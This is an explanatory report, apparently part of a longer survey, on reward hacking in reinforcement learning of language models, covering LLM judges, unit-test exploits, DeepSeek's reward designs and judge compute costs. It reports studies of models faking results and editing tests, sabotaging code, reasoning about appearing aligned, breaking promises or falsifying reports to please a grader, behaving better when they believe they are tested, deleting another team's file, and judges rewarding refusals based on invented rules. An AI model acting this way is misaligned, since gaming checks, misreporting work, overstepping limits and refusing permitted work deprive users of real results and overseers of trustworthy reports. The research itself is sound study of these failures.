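Developers can also pause training, collect the policy's latest outputs and retrain the judge on them. Ackermann and colleagues describe this as a standard solution that can be costly. It requires extra compute and trustworthy labels for the new outputs. People can supply a limited number of labels, and a program can supply many if the task allows it. A stronger model costs less than hiring people but may pass on its own errors. For example, a judge retrained on labels from Meta's gold judge would have learned to reward refusals based on invented rules.

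Changing judges also helps the developer measure exploitation. If both judges score the same recent outputs and the new judge's scores are much lower, the policy may have been exploiting the old judge. To rule out the possibility that the new judge is just stricter in general, the developer can also have both judges score some responses from before training.

The policy may still have the habits that the old judge rewarded. Resetting it to its original state, as Wolf and colleagues did, removes them but also erases whatever it learned in the meantime. Lyu and colleagues found that one repair may not last long, so it helps to measure the judge's other flaws before training.

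Developers can sometimes repair the scoring without changing the judge's weights. When agents were trained in *Maco-RL* (2026), an LLM judge penalised invalid tool calls too lightly, which contributed to repeated reward collapses on one group of tasks. The developers strengthened the programs that checked each action, allowed shorter attempts, and ended an attempt with zero reward as soon as the agent made a malformed tool call. Training then remained stable from step 170 to step 270. They made these changes together, so it isn't clear which was responsible.

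## Programmed checks are exploited too: coding tasks and models that seek reward

DeepSeek's December 2024 technical report on V3 describes rule-based validation as resistant to manipulation, and the company relied on programmed checks again for R1's reasoning tasks. That description is mostly accurate for mathematics, because the policy's output cannot change the reference answer.

Checks on code leave more room for exploitation. A unit test runs a program on a chosen input and compares the output with the expected one. Suppose the task is to write a function that squares a number, and the tests check that 2 gives 4 and 3 gives 9. A function that looks up those two inputs in a table passes without squaring anything. If the policy works as an agent, with a command line and access to the folder that holds the tests, it may also be able to edit them. R1-Zero had no such tools during training,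 so it had fewer ways to exploit its checks than most coding agents have now.

### Passing the tests without solving the task

In *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), the evaluation group METR described several cases in which models from different developers got impossibly high scores by exploiting bugs in METR's scoring code or subverting the task setup. The models had not misunderstood the tasks, since their answers to METR's questions rejected such strategies and showed an understanding that users did not want them.

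R1-Zero is a useful test of DeepSeek's assumption because every reward in its training came from a program. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) gave 13 models a command line, Python and practical tasks such as processing data, searching logs and speeding up code. A grader that the models could not access recomputed the correct results. R1-Zero exploited flaws in 13.9% of cases and DeepSeek-V3 in 0.6%, although both started from the same pretrained model.

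In one task, R1-Zero had to prepare data, train a small model and report the model's accuracy. It read the script that would check its submission and found that the script only looked for a model file and three numbers. It made up plausible numbers and submitted them with an empty model file. In its reasoning trace, it described this as "prioritizing producing a valid submission given time constraints".

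The sample was small. Each model did 180 tasks, 40 of them separate and the rest in 35 chains of up to seven tasks. If Thaman counted each task once, the two rates correspond to 25 exploits by R1-Zero and one by V3. That is still a large difference, but programmed rewards may not be its only cause, because V3 was also trained on many examples of good responses and R1-Zero was trained on none.

Many of these flaws were easy to fix. In another task, o3 copied the answers from a leftover file. Once Thaman removed access to that file, o3 solved the task honestly. Simple changes like this cut the exploit rate by 5.7 percentage points, a relative reduction of 87.7%, without lowering the success rate. Programmed checks have an advantage over LLM judges here, because an engineer can read a program to find and fix the fault but can't locate a line in a neural network that makes it overrate headings.

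A language model can also help protect a programmed check. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) gave agents programming problems where they could easily hard-code the expected outputs or edit the test files. An LLM judge was highly effective at spotting clear cases of cheating, and extra tests that the agents had not seen added little. This result is for a judge used outside training, where no policy learns from its verdicts.

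### When training amplifies a flaw

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning makes exploits of programmed checks more common or only preserves what the starting model already did. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, trace the disagreement partly to a gap between theory and practice. In theory, the best possible policy under a KL penalty gives each response a probability of

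new probability ∝ old probability × e^(reward ÷ β)

where β is the strength of the penalty. A correct answer and a wrong answer that the checker accepts both earn a reward of 1, so both are multiplied by the same factor. Suppose a policy starts out giving the correct answer 40% of the time, an accepted wrong answer 5% and rejected answers 55%. With a very weak penalty, nearly all the probability moves to the accepted answers, which gives about 89% and 11%. The wrong answer has become more common, but the correct one is still eight times as likely.

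In practice, one set of weights handles every prompt, so an update for one problem also changes the answers to others. To isolate this effect, the researchers trained a tiny network with about 100,000 parameters on 64 single-digit multiplication problems. For each problem, their checker accepted the correct answer and one wrong answer. They varied only how many problems shared the same accepted wrong answer, so the checker's false-positive rate stayed the same.

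Before training, about 13% of accepted answers were wrong. When the check accepted a different wrong answer for each problem, training reduced this share to 2.5% and raised true accuracy to 97.4%. When it accepted the same wrong answer for all 64 problems, the share ended at 16.0% on average and accuracy at 84.0%. These averages include one run that collapsed; in the median run, the share fell slightly, to 11%. At three times the learning rate, a shared wrong answer became much more common in all ten runs.

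The advantage calculation explains the pattern, as it did for Lyu and colleagues' flawed judges. Here, updates from other problems also affect how often the policy gives a shared wrong answer. Roughly, the answer becomes more common when the share of prompts that accept it exceeds the policy's overall pass rate, though this holds only under simplifying assumptions that the experiment partly violates. The answer can therefore spread early in training, when the policy passes few problems, and become less common later. In a control where each problem had separate parameters, sharing the wrong answer made almost no difference.

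A network that learns multiplication tables is very different from a coding agent, but the result suggests that the test-suite flaws that deserve attention first are those a model can exploit on many problems. Unlike a hard-coded output, which works on only one problem, editing the test file may work on nearly all of them, so training will reinforce it repeatedly. In the experiment, two repairs to the checker that removed the same number of errors led to final accuracies up to 38 points apart.

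### From cheating on tests to sabotage

A policy that cheats on programming tests may do harm beyond producing bad code. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published evidence of this in November 2025, in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They taught a pretrained model about ways to cheat on coding tests, either through extra training documents or through the prompt. They then trained it by reinforcement learning in coding environments from Anthropic's production training, chosen because they were known to be exploitable.

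The model learned to cheat, as expected. At about the same time, its behaviour also got worse on evaluations unrelated to passing unit tests, in ways the training had never rewarded. It cooperated with malicious users and reasoned about harmful goals. When the researchers had it work on the code for their own project, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time. When they asked it simple questions, such as what its goals were, about half of its responses contained reasoning about how to appear aligned.

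Ordinary safety training on chat prompts fixed the model's behaviour in chats but not in agentic tasks. Changing one line of the prompt during training, to tell the model that cheating was acceptable in these environments, worked better. The model still cheated almost every time, but its other misbehaviour fell by 75% to 90%. The programming tricks were the same in both cases, so the spread to other misbehaviour must have depended on the model learning the tricks as something forbidden.

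The researchers had taught the model about the tricks and selected environments where they worked, so their experiment shows what can happen once a policy learns to cheat, but not how often ordinary training leads to cheating. *Supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises* provides similar evidence without reinforcement learning. Language models fine-tuned on examples of cheating that did little harm became more likely to cheat on tasks where doing so required serious harm, although their awareness of being evaluated may have influenced the result.

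### Exploiting a flaw and seeking reward

OpenAI and the safety research group Apollo Research asked a checkpoint of o3 (a copy saved late in training) for a random odd number. The prompt also contained what looked like stray data, which mentioned a grader that rewarded even numbers. The model reasoned that it should output an even number and answered 4.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, define a model as reward-seeking to the extent that it represents its grader, the process that scores its outputs, and acts on its beliefs about what that grader rewards. Their blog post, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), distinguishes this from reward hacking. A model may hack its reward without seeking it, for example if it has picked up the habit of marking difficult tests to be skipped but does not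 represent a grader. Conversely, a reward-seeking model may do honest work for as long as it believes that its grader rewards honest work.

Reward-seeking is hard to measure because a reward-seeking model and a well-intentioned one behave identically when the grader rewards what the developer wants. Reading the reasoning trace helps only when the model writes down its beliefs. Tests that state a grader's preference in the prompt can also mislead, because a capable model may recognise that it is being tested. In one transcript, a model chose the user's preference because it expected graders to reward that choice.

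The researchers therefore changed the models' beliefs by fine-tuning them on thousands of documents, such as news articles, company memos and academic papers. A language model wrote these documents as if a particular claim were true. For example, some reported that OpenAI's code grader favoured list comprehensions, a compact way of building a list in Python, over ordinary loops. The documents never showed an AI model acting on the preference, so the models had no examples of that behaviour to copy.

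A single belief was not enough. A model that learns that the grader likes comprehensions may infer that users like them too, and write them for the users' sake. The researchers solved this by setting two parties against each other and training two copies of the model. One copy learned that the grader preferred comprehensions while users preferred loops, and the other learned the reverse. The measure is

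grader gap = share of comprehensions in the first copy − share in the second

If the first copy uses comprehensions in 80% of programs and the second in 30%, the gap is 50 points in the grader's favour. If the documents had increased the use of comprehensions only by mentioning them, both copies would use them equally often and the gap would be zero. A model that followed users' preferences over the grader's would have a negative gap.

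To check the method, the researchers trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b to please the grader, users and OpenAI's leadership, respectively. On short Python tasks, the gaps correctly showed which party each version was trained to please. On three other sets of tasks, the version trained to please users still leaned slightly towards the grader, possibly because the training had not fully overcome the original model's lean in that direction.

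### Successive o3 checkpoints

The main experiment used four checkpoints from a reinforcement learning run for o3 that trained only for capabilities, with no safety training. Højmark and colleagues fine-tuned 36 copies of each checkpoint, one for each combination of three harmless coding style choices, every pairing of four parties, and both directions. The fourth party, European Union law, was a control because it should have little bearing on style choices such as which quotation marks to use.

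The gap in the grader's favour between the grader and each other party grew from early to late checkpoints, on average across 14 sets of coding tasks. Gaps between the other parties changed little. The increase was clear on short Python tasks, but the evidence was mixed on some longer agentic tasks.

The researchers examined whether the gap rose because later checkpoints absorb the documents better or because their reasoning traces are longer, and found that neither adequately explained the rise. The flat gaps between other parties don't rule out the first explanation on their own, because a model with no preference between users and leadership would show no gap however well it had learned the documents.

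They then tested honesty instead of coding style. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but it could complete the task only by using that tool. One set of documents said that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and the other set said the opposite. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

| Checkpoint | Believes grader rewards finishing the task | Believes grader rewards honesty | Gap |
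|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Before the fine-tuning, the late checkpoint had broken its promise about as often as it did in the 87% condition, so telling it that the grader rewarded finishing the task changed little. Telling it that the grader rewarded honesty, however, made it keep its word. A second test, in which the model could succeed only by falsifying a report to regulators, gave similar results.

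The evidence comes from one training run of one model family, and these checkpoints are not the o3 that OpenAI released. The method also needed a lot of adjustment before it worked reliably, so a small gap in another model might only mean that the documents had not had their intended effect. Højmark and colleagues report related evidence from Anthropic, which found an internal representation of the grader in Claude Fable 5 and found that suppressing it lowered the reward the model earned in training.

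### Does the grader have to be a model?

All of these behaviours can occur even when the grader is not a neural network. In Anthropic's experiment, the policy cheated on coding tests. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, found the same kind of divergence in text versions of simple grid games, where reinforcement learning on the visible reward widened the gap between that reward and a hidden measure of what the designers wanted.

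Programmed rewards can increase reward-seeking too. Redwood Research had trained two models, gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5, on coding tasks scored by unit tests, and both had learned to edit the test files. Højmark and colleagues applied their method to these models. For the choice between comprehensions and loops, the average gap in the grader's favour was 33 points in the original gpt-oss-120b and 86 in Redwood's version. For Kimi K2.5, it rose only from 2 to 15. The documents never mentioned test files, so at least gpt-oss-120b had learned something broader than editing them. The o3 run is weaker evidence for this, because the comparison between checkpoints doesn't separate the effect of programmed rewards from that of other rewards.

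The type of grader does affect which flaws a policy can find. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) recounts how one of OpenAI's reward models gave higher scores to outputs that mentioned goblins and similar creatures. Policies learned to mention them, and OpenAI used some of their outputs to train further models, which then did the same. A program that checks whether an answer matches the correct one would not have rewarded these mentions. But a program that counts passed tests can't detect that the policy has rewritten the tests, which a judge reading the changes probably would.

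DeepSeek's assumption is therefore sound for a policy that submits one answer to a mathematics problem, but much weaker for an agent that can read and change files in its environment.

### Current cheating rates

The newest models from some developers rarely cheat, at least in tests. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker* from Gray Swan, an AI security company, reports how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), cheating here includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose and crossing a boundary the agent should respect. One agent, asked to free up storage space, deleted a large file that another team was using. The table combines figures from both sources.

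| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The figures are uncertain, with a range of 1.2% to 7.8% for Opus 5.5, but the differences between the top and bottom of the table are far too large to be chance. They also suggest rapid change. In June 2026, using one of its standard agent set-ups, METR had recorded a higher cheating rate for GPT-5.6 Sol than for any other public model. In July, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reported that all five models in a British government test had cheated on cybersecurity tasks.

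These results don't conflict with the findings about o3, because Gray Swan tested finished products, while OpenAI and Apollo examined checkpoints without safety training. It is quite possible that capability training increases reward-seeking and that later training suppresses most of the visible cheating.

Low rates of cheating can also depend on the circumstances of the evaluation. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) told agents based on six leading models that their work would be accepted if it passed the visible tests. A third of the agents cheated in the first round, and 94% did after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted.

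Claude Fable 5.2 may cheat less when it believes it is being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), a researcher writing as peralice placed the model in an environment designed to tempt it into a shortcut. It took the shortcut in 34% of attempts, compared with 57% for Fable 5.1, which fits the general improvement. When the prompt also stated that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7% for Fable 5.2 but only to 53% for Fable 5.1. This was a few days' work on one artificial environment, and peralice calls it very tentative. If the pattern holds more widely, some of the low scores on cheating benchmarks reflect the model's belief that it is being tested, and it would cheat more in ordinary use.

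## DeepSeek-V4: a model that grades work no program can check

Policies can exploit a program that checks their work, but no program can grade an essay, a piece of advice or an ordinary written proof. DeepSeek did not use neural reward models for R1's reasoning tasks in January 2025, but it used neural networks to score other work before and after that. In V4, the policy itself grades such work. DeepSeek released the larger V4 model on April 23, according to NVIDIA's *deepseek ai deepseek v4 pro* (2026).

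DeepSeek still uses programs and test cases to grade V4 on tasks that are easy to verify, as it did for R1. It changed how it grades all other tasks, for which R1's training used reward models that returned a single number.

### V3's reward model and its written reasons

A month before R1, the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) described a reward model that checked whether a response matched a free-text reference answer. When a question had no reference answer, as in creative writing, the model scored the response using only the question and the response. DeepSeek trained it on preference data that contained both each reward and the reasoning behind it, and wrote that this helps limit reward hacking "in specific tasks". The report did not name the tasks or compare the model with one trained on rewards alone.

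The idea is plausible because a score that follows from reasons the network has already written is more likely to depend on what the response contains than on, for example, its length. But written reasons can also lead to a wrong score, as they did when Huang and colleagues' judge reasoned its way to accepting a lone bracket.

V3 graded responses too. On RewardBench, which tests whether a judge can pick the better of two responses, it was right 87.0% of the time, and 89.6% when DeepSeek took the majority of six verdicts. Voting helped most on reasoning questions, raising accuracy from 84.3% to 89.2%, and made no difference on easy chat questions. In 2024, DeepSeek was already using these votes to train V3, as feedback on the model's own answers to open-ended questions. It reported a significant improvement in subjective evaluations but gave no figures for the effect.

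### DeepSeek-GRM: a judge that writes its own criteria

*Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, April 2025) introduced DeepSeek-GRM, a generative reward model for requests of any kind. The model reads a request and one or more responses, writes the principles a good response should follow, critiques each response against those principles, and scores it from 1 to 10.

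A preliminary test showed why the judge needed training to write these principles. On a set of difficult chat comparisons, GPT-4o picked the better response 76.1% of the time without principles and 75.9% with principles it had written. When the researchers kept only principles that had led to correct verdicts, accuracy rose to 77.8%. Google's Gemma-2-27B improved more, from 59.1% without principles to 68.0% with the filtered ones. Good principles help, but this filter works only when the better response is already known.

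The researchers trained Gemma-2-27B in two stages of 900 steps each. The first stage used about 1.07 million general instruction examples and 186,000 evaluations by an older DeepSeek model. That model wrote three evaluations for each set of responses. The researchers discarded evaluations with the wrong verdict, and dropped the whole set as too easy if all three were right. In some cases they also gave the older model the correct verdict and had it write an evaluation to match, but it sometimes took shortcuts instead of examining the responses.

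The second stage was reinforcement learning with GRPO on 237,000 examples. The judge earned +1 if it gave its highest score to the response known to be best, and −1 otherwise. A program could check this by comparing scores, so DeepSeek trained the judge with a rule-based reward. The KL penalty had a coefficient of 0.08, 80 times R1's. When the penalty was too weak, the judge tended to collapse on some kinds of comparison, including ordinary chat and harmlessness.

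### From 1 sample to 32

A reward model that outputs only a number gives the same response the same score every time. DeepSeek-GRM generates its text by random sampling, so it can write different principles and give different scores each time. The researchers sampled it repeatedly and added up the scores. Suppose three evaluations give two essays 7 and 7, 8 and 6, and 6 and 7. The first is a tie and the third favours the second essay, but the first essay has the higher total, 21 to 20. With 32 samples, totals can range from 32 to 320, which allows much finer distinctions than a scale of 1 to 10.

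Some evaluations are poor, so the researchers also trained a second network to predict whether an evaluation had reached the right verdict. They used its predictions to discard the worse half of the evaluations before adding up the scores. The table shows the judges' average accuracy over four sets of comparisons. All the judges started from Gemma-2-27B.

| Judge | 1 sample | 8 samples | 32 samples |
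|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-GRM | 67.9 | 70.6 | 71.0 |
| DeepSeek-GRM, worse half discarded | – | 72.0 | 72.8 |
| Judge that names the better of two responses | 67.0 | 67.6 | – |
| Judge that writes a critique, then outputs a number | 68.5 | 68.8 | – |

Most of the gain from adding up scores came from the first eight samples, and the next 24 added only 0.4 points. Comparing the total with a single evaluation whose words were picked at random also overstates the gain. When DeepSeek-GRM always chose its most probable next word, one evaluation scored 69.9, and 32 samples improved on that by only 1.1 points. Discarding poor evaluations added another 1.8 points, and the network that discarded them was itself a reward model that outputs a single number.

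The principles raised the score more than the first 31 repetitions did. With one evaluation, the full model scored 69.9, and a version trained without the principles scored 67.5.

Of the four sets, DeepSeek-GRM was weakest on the one where a program would have been most useful, which asks which of two responses is correct on subjects such as mathematics, science and code. DeepSeek-GRM was right 59.8% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing and 66.7% for a conventional reward model trained on compatible data. When the researchers gave DeepSeek-GRM the correct answer as a reference, its accuracy rose to 91.6%. This fits DeepSeek's practice of using language models to judge answers to reasoning questions only when the models have something to compare the answers with.

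The conventional reward model was less consistent across subjects. It picked the most harmless of several responses in 33.6% of cases, compared with 57.0% for DeepSeek-GRM. For a developer who needs one judge for every kind of request, consistency may matter more than a small difference in the average.

Liu, Wang and colleagues did not train a policy against DeepSeek-GRM, so their results measure its accuracy on fixed tests. Such accuracy later proved a poor predictor of how reliable judges remain during training. The team left the model's use in reinforcement learning to future work and noted that it was much slower than a reward model of the same size.

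### A verifier for written proofs

DeepSeek had left proofs out of R1's training because they are hard to check. Checking the final answer is not enough, because a model can reach a correct one through faulty reasoning, and many theorems have no final answer to check. One solution is to write proofs in a formal language such as Lean, so that a program can check every step. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) instead trained a language model to check proofs written in ordinary mathematical prose, without a reference solution.

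The researchers collected 17,503 problems from mathematics contests, had a DeepSeek model write proofs, and asked mathematicians to score a sample. A complete and rigorous proof earned 1, a sound proof with small errors or gaps 0.5, and a fundamentally flawed one 0. The verifier learned to write an analysis and give a score, with the reward

reward = 1 − |verifier's score − expert's score|

and no reward at all if it ignored the required format.

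This reward also had a loophole. If an expert gave a proof 0.5, a verifier that also gave it 0.5 earned full marks even if the errors it described did not exist. The researchers therefore had mathematicians grade the verifier's analyses, and trained a second model, the meta-verifier, to check whether the reported errors are real and whether they justify the score. The researchers multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's grade, so a correct score supported by invented errors could now earn nothing.

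With this change, the average quality of the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the scores stayed as accurate as before. The meta-verifier produced both these quality figures and part of the training reward, so the figures might hide errors that it misses. But its task is easier than the verifier's, because checking a reported error is easier than finding one.

The researchers then used the verifier as the reward for a policy that writes proofs. They noticed that when the policy wrote a proof and assessed it in the same response, it tended to call the proof correct even if the verifier easily found flaws. They made honest assessment part of the reward:

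reward = 0.76 × proof score + 0.24 × self-assessment score

The self-assessment score is high only if the policy's grade matches the verifier's and the meta-verifier finds the policy's analysis accurate. A correct proof with an accurate assessment scores 1. A flawed proof scores up to 0.24 if the policy grades it as flawed, and 0 if the policy grades it as perfect. The scheme still depends on the verifier's accuracy, because a flawed proof can score 1 if both the verifier and the policy grade it as perfect.

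As the policy improved, its errors became harder to find, so the verifier needed new training examples. The researchers ran the verifier many times on each new proof and had the meta-verifier check the errors it reported. If enough analyses gave the lowest score and survived this check, the proof received that score. If no analysis found a real error, it received a perfect score of 1. The researchers discarded unclear cases or sent them to experts. In the last two rounds, this procedure replaced all human labels. DeepSeek reports that the labels agreed well with experts' judgments but gives no figure. If the verifier missed an error every time, the flawed proof would have entered the training data with a score of 1.

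Human experts graded the model's contest proofs. The model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates, where the best human score was 90. For each problem, it started with 64 proofs, ran 64 checks on each, and refined the best ones for up to 16 rounds. The proofs that experts judged complete had passed all 64 checks.

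This is some of the best evidence for model-based rewards, because people whose judgments were not part of the training reward confirmed the results. If the policy had only learned to get high scores from the verifier, mathematicians would have rejected its proofs. But the experts graded only the highest-scoring proofs, so their grades do not show how often the verifier accepted flawed proofs during training. Checking proofs with a program was also a strong alternative. Shao and colleagues note that Seed-Prover, which writes formal proofs, also solved five of the six Olympiad problems.

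### Thousands of steps with a judge

In December 2025, DeepSeek added a judge to its main training run. According to *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), programs scored reasoning and agent tasks, while a generative reward model scored general requests against a separate rubric for each prompt. For questions that require web searches, DeepSeek used some data with checkable answers and some that the judge scored against rubrics. An experimental version, V3.2-Speciale, also used the proof verifier's reward method.

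DeepSeek used R1's reward models only for the last 400 steps. For V3.2, it combined reasoning, agent tasks and general requests in one stage that lasted thousands of steps, so the judge seems to have been in use for much longer. DeepSeek doesn't give the exact number of steps or the share of outputs that the judge scored. The run shows that DeepSeek was willing to train with a judge for that long and got a usable model. But DeepSeek published no curve of the judge's scores against human ratings, so we can't tell how much of the rise in those scores reflected better outputs.

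A change to GRPO may have helped. The formula in *DeepSeek-V3.2* subtracts the group's average score but no longer divides by the standard deviation. Scores of 0.02, 0.01, 0.01 and 0 gave advantages of about 1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41 under the old formula and give 0.01, 0, 0 and −0.01 under the new one. Small, groundless differences in a judge's scores therefore have little effect on training. DeepSeek does not present this change as a defence against reward hacking, and it does not protect against flaws in the judge that produce large differences in score.

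### V4's reward design

For V4, DeepSeek trained a separate specialist for each domain, such as mathematics, coding, agent tasks and following instructions. Each specialist first learned from examples and then went through reinforcement learning with GRPO. Programs and test cases scored the easy-to-verify tasks. For the others, *DeepSeek-V4* describes three changes:

- DeepSeek stopped using reward models that output a single number.
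- It prepared training data with rubrics, and a generative reward model graded the policy's outputs with their help.
- It used the policy's own network as this judge, and trained it by reinforcement learning to judge as well as to answer.

DeepSeek argues that the judge can then draw on the policy's reasoning ability, and that this results in "highly robust scoring". It also says the method needs only a small, varied set of human annotations, whereas a conventional reward model needs many.

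DeepSeek leaves out most of what an outsider would need to test these claims. It does not state how many prompts had rubrics, who wrote the rubrics, how it rewarded the judge for good verdicts, or how many steps the specialists trained for. Its description of the training includes no comparison with a separate judge or a conventional reward model, and no measurement of reward hacking. DeepSeek may have trained the judge much as it trained DeepSeek-GRM, with human labels as the standard, but this is a guess.

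The last stage of V4's training contains a possible safeguard that DeepSeek does not describe as one. Instead of a final round of reinforcement learning on all tasks together, DeepSeek merged more than ten specialists into one model through on-policy distillation. The final model, called the student, writes its own outputs, and at each token it learns to match the probabilities that the relevant specialist would have given. The training minimises

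loss = w₁ × KL(student, specialist 1) + w₂ × KL(student, specialist 2) + …

where each weight w reflects the importance of a specialist. No judge scores the student in this stage, so the student has no score to exploit.

Separate specialists might also have prevented the damage in DeepSeek's Codeforces plot, where a model trained against a helpfulness reward model became worse at programming. In V4, the student can learn programming from a specialist trained without a helpfulness judge. But the student also copies its teachers' flaws, so if the specialist for general requests has learned to flatter a judge, the student will probably learn to flatter as well.

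### Should a policy grade itself?

The main argument for using one network as both policy and judge is that a separate judge falls behind as the policy improves. A shared network can apply what it learns about solving problems to judging solutions. *URPO* (2025) describes the two roles as a player and a referee that improve together. Its training combines problems with checkable answers, open-ended requests and human preferences, so the network gets outside correction in both roles.

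*AudioRSI* (2026) uses a similar arrangement for models that reason about sound. A copy of the policy compares its lines of reasoning in pairs, and each earns the share of comparisons it wins, with a tie counting as half. The total reward is

reward = outcome reward + α × share of comparisons won

Suppose the outcome reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and α is 0.5. A correct answer that loses every comparison then gets a total of 1, while a wrong answer that wins them all gets only 0.5. The self-assessment can rank one correct answer above another, but it can't rank a wrong answer above a correct one. V4's general requests have no such outcome reward, so their reward depends more on the judge.

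The main argument against self-grading is that a network is likely to miss the same errors when it judges as when it writes. Zhou found that other networks, even from different families, can miss them too. After a policy had trained on its own verdicts, a judge from the same family with 3.5 times as many parameters accepted 77% of its wrong answers. Judges from three different families all accepted the policy's wrong answer in 255 cases where they had not all accepted its answer before training. In 117 of these cases, none of the three had accepted the earlier answer, which shows that the policy had moved towards new errors that all three judges missed.

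The damage depended on how often the judge accepted its own wrong answers. In Zhou's experiment, the original Qwen model accepted 65% of them, and a Llama model only 13%. When the Llama model trained on its own verdicts, the judge's approval again rose without a matching rise in accuracy, but the effect was weaker. A developer can measure this rate before training, at least on questions with known answers.

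Shared weights are one problem with using a policy as its own judge, and false alarms are another. *RLVP* (2026) compared a policy that looked for violations in its own work with a program that looked for the same violations. In a setting where every attempt failed the task, training with the program's verdicts worked in every run, while training with the policy's verdicts achieved nothing. The policy caught every violation but also raised false alarms about 6% of the time, an error rate that would look good in most tests of judges. A frozen copy of the policy failed in the same way, so the cause was the false alarms and not the link between policy and judge.

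*Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop* (2025) tested different kinds of reward error by adding them to an arithmetic task. Rewards became unstable when the errors tracked the policy's confidence. This is a particular risk if the same network supplies both the answer and the score.

A judge that consistently undervalues good answers can also do harm. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026) reports that when a judge tends to score a certain kind of correct answer too low, the trained policy can learn to consistently refuse to give such answers. Using a panel of judges did not solve this if its members shared the same tendency.

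Rubrics that the policy did not write can limit these problems, because they fix part of the standard in advance. A model that writes its own rubric can choose a few trivial criteria that any answer would meet. *Think-with-Rubrics* (2026) therefore also scores each answer against a reference rubric that the model did not write. DeepSeek's rubrics may serve the same purpose in V4, if the policy did not write them. The judge could still misread an answer, for example by accepting a statement in it that a criterion has been met.

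DeepSeek's proof work suggests that models have to be trained to grade their own work honestly. The policy graded its proofs too highly until a separately trained verifier rewarded it for reporting their errors. After that, its grades were good enough to pick its better proofs, as measured by the verifier rather than human experts. V4's small set of human annotations might provide a similar correction for general requests. Testing that would require two training runs, one in which the policy and judge share a network and one with a separate judge of similar accuracy, and people to rate responses from several points in each.

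### Other developers

Several other developers use written criteria in training or in preparing their data. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) lists the Chinese models Kimi K2, GLM-5 and Qwen3 alongside DeepSeek-V4. For chat and role-playing data, GLM-5's developers defined criteria such as creativity, coherence and consistency over long dialogues. OpenAI also uses LLM judges in reinforcement learning, as it confirmed in its disclosure about accidentally graded reasoning traces. According to the survey, developers often document these practices only in part, so it can be unclear whether a company used a rubric once, to select examples, or throughout a long run.

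## What a judge costs in compute

DeepSeek objected to neural reward models partly because retraining them takes computing power. Training a judge in the first place also takes computing power, as well as labels that someone has to collect. The judge then occupies GPUs (the chips that run neural networks) throughout the reinforcement learning run and has to score every output.

Researchers usually measure compute in GPU-hours. One GPU-hour is one chip running for an hour. Nvidia's A100 is older and slower than its H100 and H800, so GPU-hours on different chips are only roughly comparable.

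### Scoring outputs and hosting the judge

In Meta's experiment, Liu and colleagues trained each policy on four machines with eight A100s each, and used another four only to run the reasoning judge. A run of 1,200 steps took about 120 hours, or about 7,680 GPU-hours across all 64 GPUs. The judge's machines accounted for half of that, although the judge had at most 8 billion parameters.

A judge needs memory for all its parameters even while it is idle, so hosting it takes resources beyond the compute used for scoring. For example, gpt-oss-120b uses only 5.1 billion of its 117 billion parameters for each token, so it needs far more memory than its speed would suggest. *Enhancing LLM-based Search Agents via Contribution Weighted Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) used this model to judge each round of a search agent's work. Training took 11.7 hours on five GPUs, one of them reserved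 for the judge, compared with 8.8 hours on four GPUs for ordinary GRPO. The paper reports a 33% increase in time, but GPU-hours rose by 66%, from 35.2 to 58.5.

A slow judge can also leave the policy's GPUs idle. *DecomposeRL* (Roy Dipta, Padia and Ferraro, 2026) trained a policy to check factual claims by breaking them into smaller questions. A 32-billion-parameter judge, called several times per question, supplied most of the rewards. With one H100 for training and another for the judge, the run took 120 hours. When much smaller networks replaced the judge, a single H100 did all the training and scoring in 48 hours. The training GPU in the first run was therefore probably idle for at least 72 of the 120 hours.

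### A worked example with R1's batch size

Liu and colleagues' 8-billion-parameter judges generated an average of 43, 200 or 982 tokens of reasoning per verdict, depending on whether they had learned from gpt-oss-120b at low, medium or high effort. Policies trained with the higher-effort judges also had higher gold scores.

The table applies these lengths to one training step of R1, with 16 outputs for each of 32 prompts. It is only an illustration combining two studies, since DeepSeek did not use such a judge.

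| Method | Verdicts | Tokens the judge writes |
|---|---|---|
| Score each output, low effort | 512 | 22,000 |
| Score each output, medium effort | 512 | 103,000 |
| Score each output, high effort | 512 | 503,000 |
| Compare all pairs, high effort | 3,840 | 3.8 million |

The 16 outputs for each prompt form 16 × 15 ÷ 2 = 120 pairs, so 32 prompts require 3,840 comparisons. The last row is accurate only if the judge writes as much to compare two outputs as to score one.

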